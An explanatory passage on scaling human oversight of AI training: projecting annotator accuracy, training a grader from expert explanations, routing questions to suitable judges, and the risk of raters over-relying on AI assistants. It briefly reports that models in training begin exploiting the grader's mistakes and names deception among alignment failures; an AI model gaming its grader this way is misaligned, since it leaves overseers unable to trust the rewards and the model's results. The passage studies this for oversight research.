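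Projecting an annotator's accuracy from easier questions to harder ones fails if the harder ones are difficult for a different reason. For example, a physician's accuracy in comparing two treatments may decline slowly as the treatments get closer in quality, then drop sharply when the answer depends on statistics. Someone also has to place the new questions on the difficulty scale without knowing their answers.

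Results with AI models give another reason for caution. In an Anthropic project from August 2026, AI agents developed methods for reducing ten alignment failures, such as deception, that benchmarks could measure. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But most leading models were near chance at agreeing with experts on TASTE. Success at the first task was a poor guide to success at the second, though the tasks differ in more than how easily someone can check the results.

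### Learning more from each expert answer

When competent judges exist but have little time, a team can try to learn more from each judgment. Ye and Benton have the expert write an explanation along with a score. A smaller model learns from these explanations to grade outputs the way the expert would, and then supplies the rewards during training. When the model being trained starts to exploit the grader's mistakes, the team collects new feedback from the expert and updates the grader.

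The experiments covered two tasks, writing short stories and planning alignment experiments. A stronger AI model stood in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs, and the table shows how much of the resulting improvement other methods achieved.

| How the smaller grader learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
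| Feedback placed in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning on the full explanations worked much better than fine-tuning on the scores alone, because the score-only grader was exploited sooner during training. For the research plans, putting the feedback in the prompt was no better than using no feedback. Ye and Benton also tried sending the expert the outputs on which the grader's scores varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method was better than choosing outputs at random, though they tested this only with feedback in prompts.

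The savings might be smaller with human experts, who get tired. Scores from different people would also vary more than the AI expert's repeated scores for the same story, which typically varied by only four or five points out of 100. Even a tenfold saving leaves roughly 10,000 judgments, which would cost $900,000 if each took an hour at $90.

The approach combines well with routing, which determines whose judgment the grader learns from. But the grader will also learn the chosen expert's mistakes, so adding routing does not raise the limit on how accurately the grader can judge.

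### Routing and AI assistance

Routing is meant to find a better judge for a query, while AI assistance is meant to help a given judge do better. An assistant can search the literature, run code or point out a possible flaw, so a physician given relevant evidence may be able to judge an answer that no physician could judge alone. An assistant with access to the files or logs can also reveal evidence that was hidden from every judge.

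Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested both approaches on checking facts in AI outputs. Choosing between human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. Giving the human raters an AI assistant improved their accuracy further, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

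Overreliance is a particular problem for a team that catches mistakes by having several annotators judge the same comparison. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three copy an assistant that is right 80% of the time, their majority is right only 80% of the time. HelpSteer3's annotators could search the internet but not use language models, which gave some protection against this.

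A team can use the assistant to make routing more precise. For the infusion pump question, it could break each answer into claims, suggest which specialist should check each one, and gather the evidence they need. The specialists should record a first judgment before they see the assistant's verdict. They should also judge some comparisons without the assistant, so that the team can tell how much it helps and whether it leads specialists to make the same errors.

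The router needs a competence estimate for each judge both with and without the assistant, because the assistant can change which judge is more accurate. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone and 82% with the assistant, because they rarely consult it, while a generalist improves from 60% to 85%. The router should send the question to the generalist if the assistant is available and to the physician otherwise.
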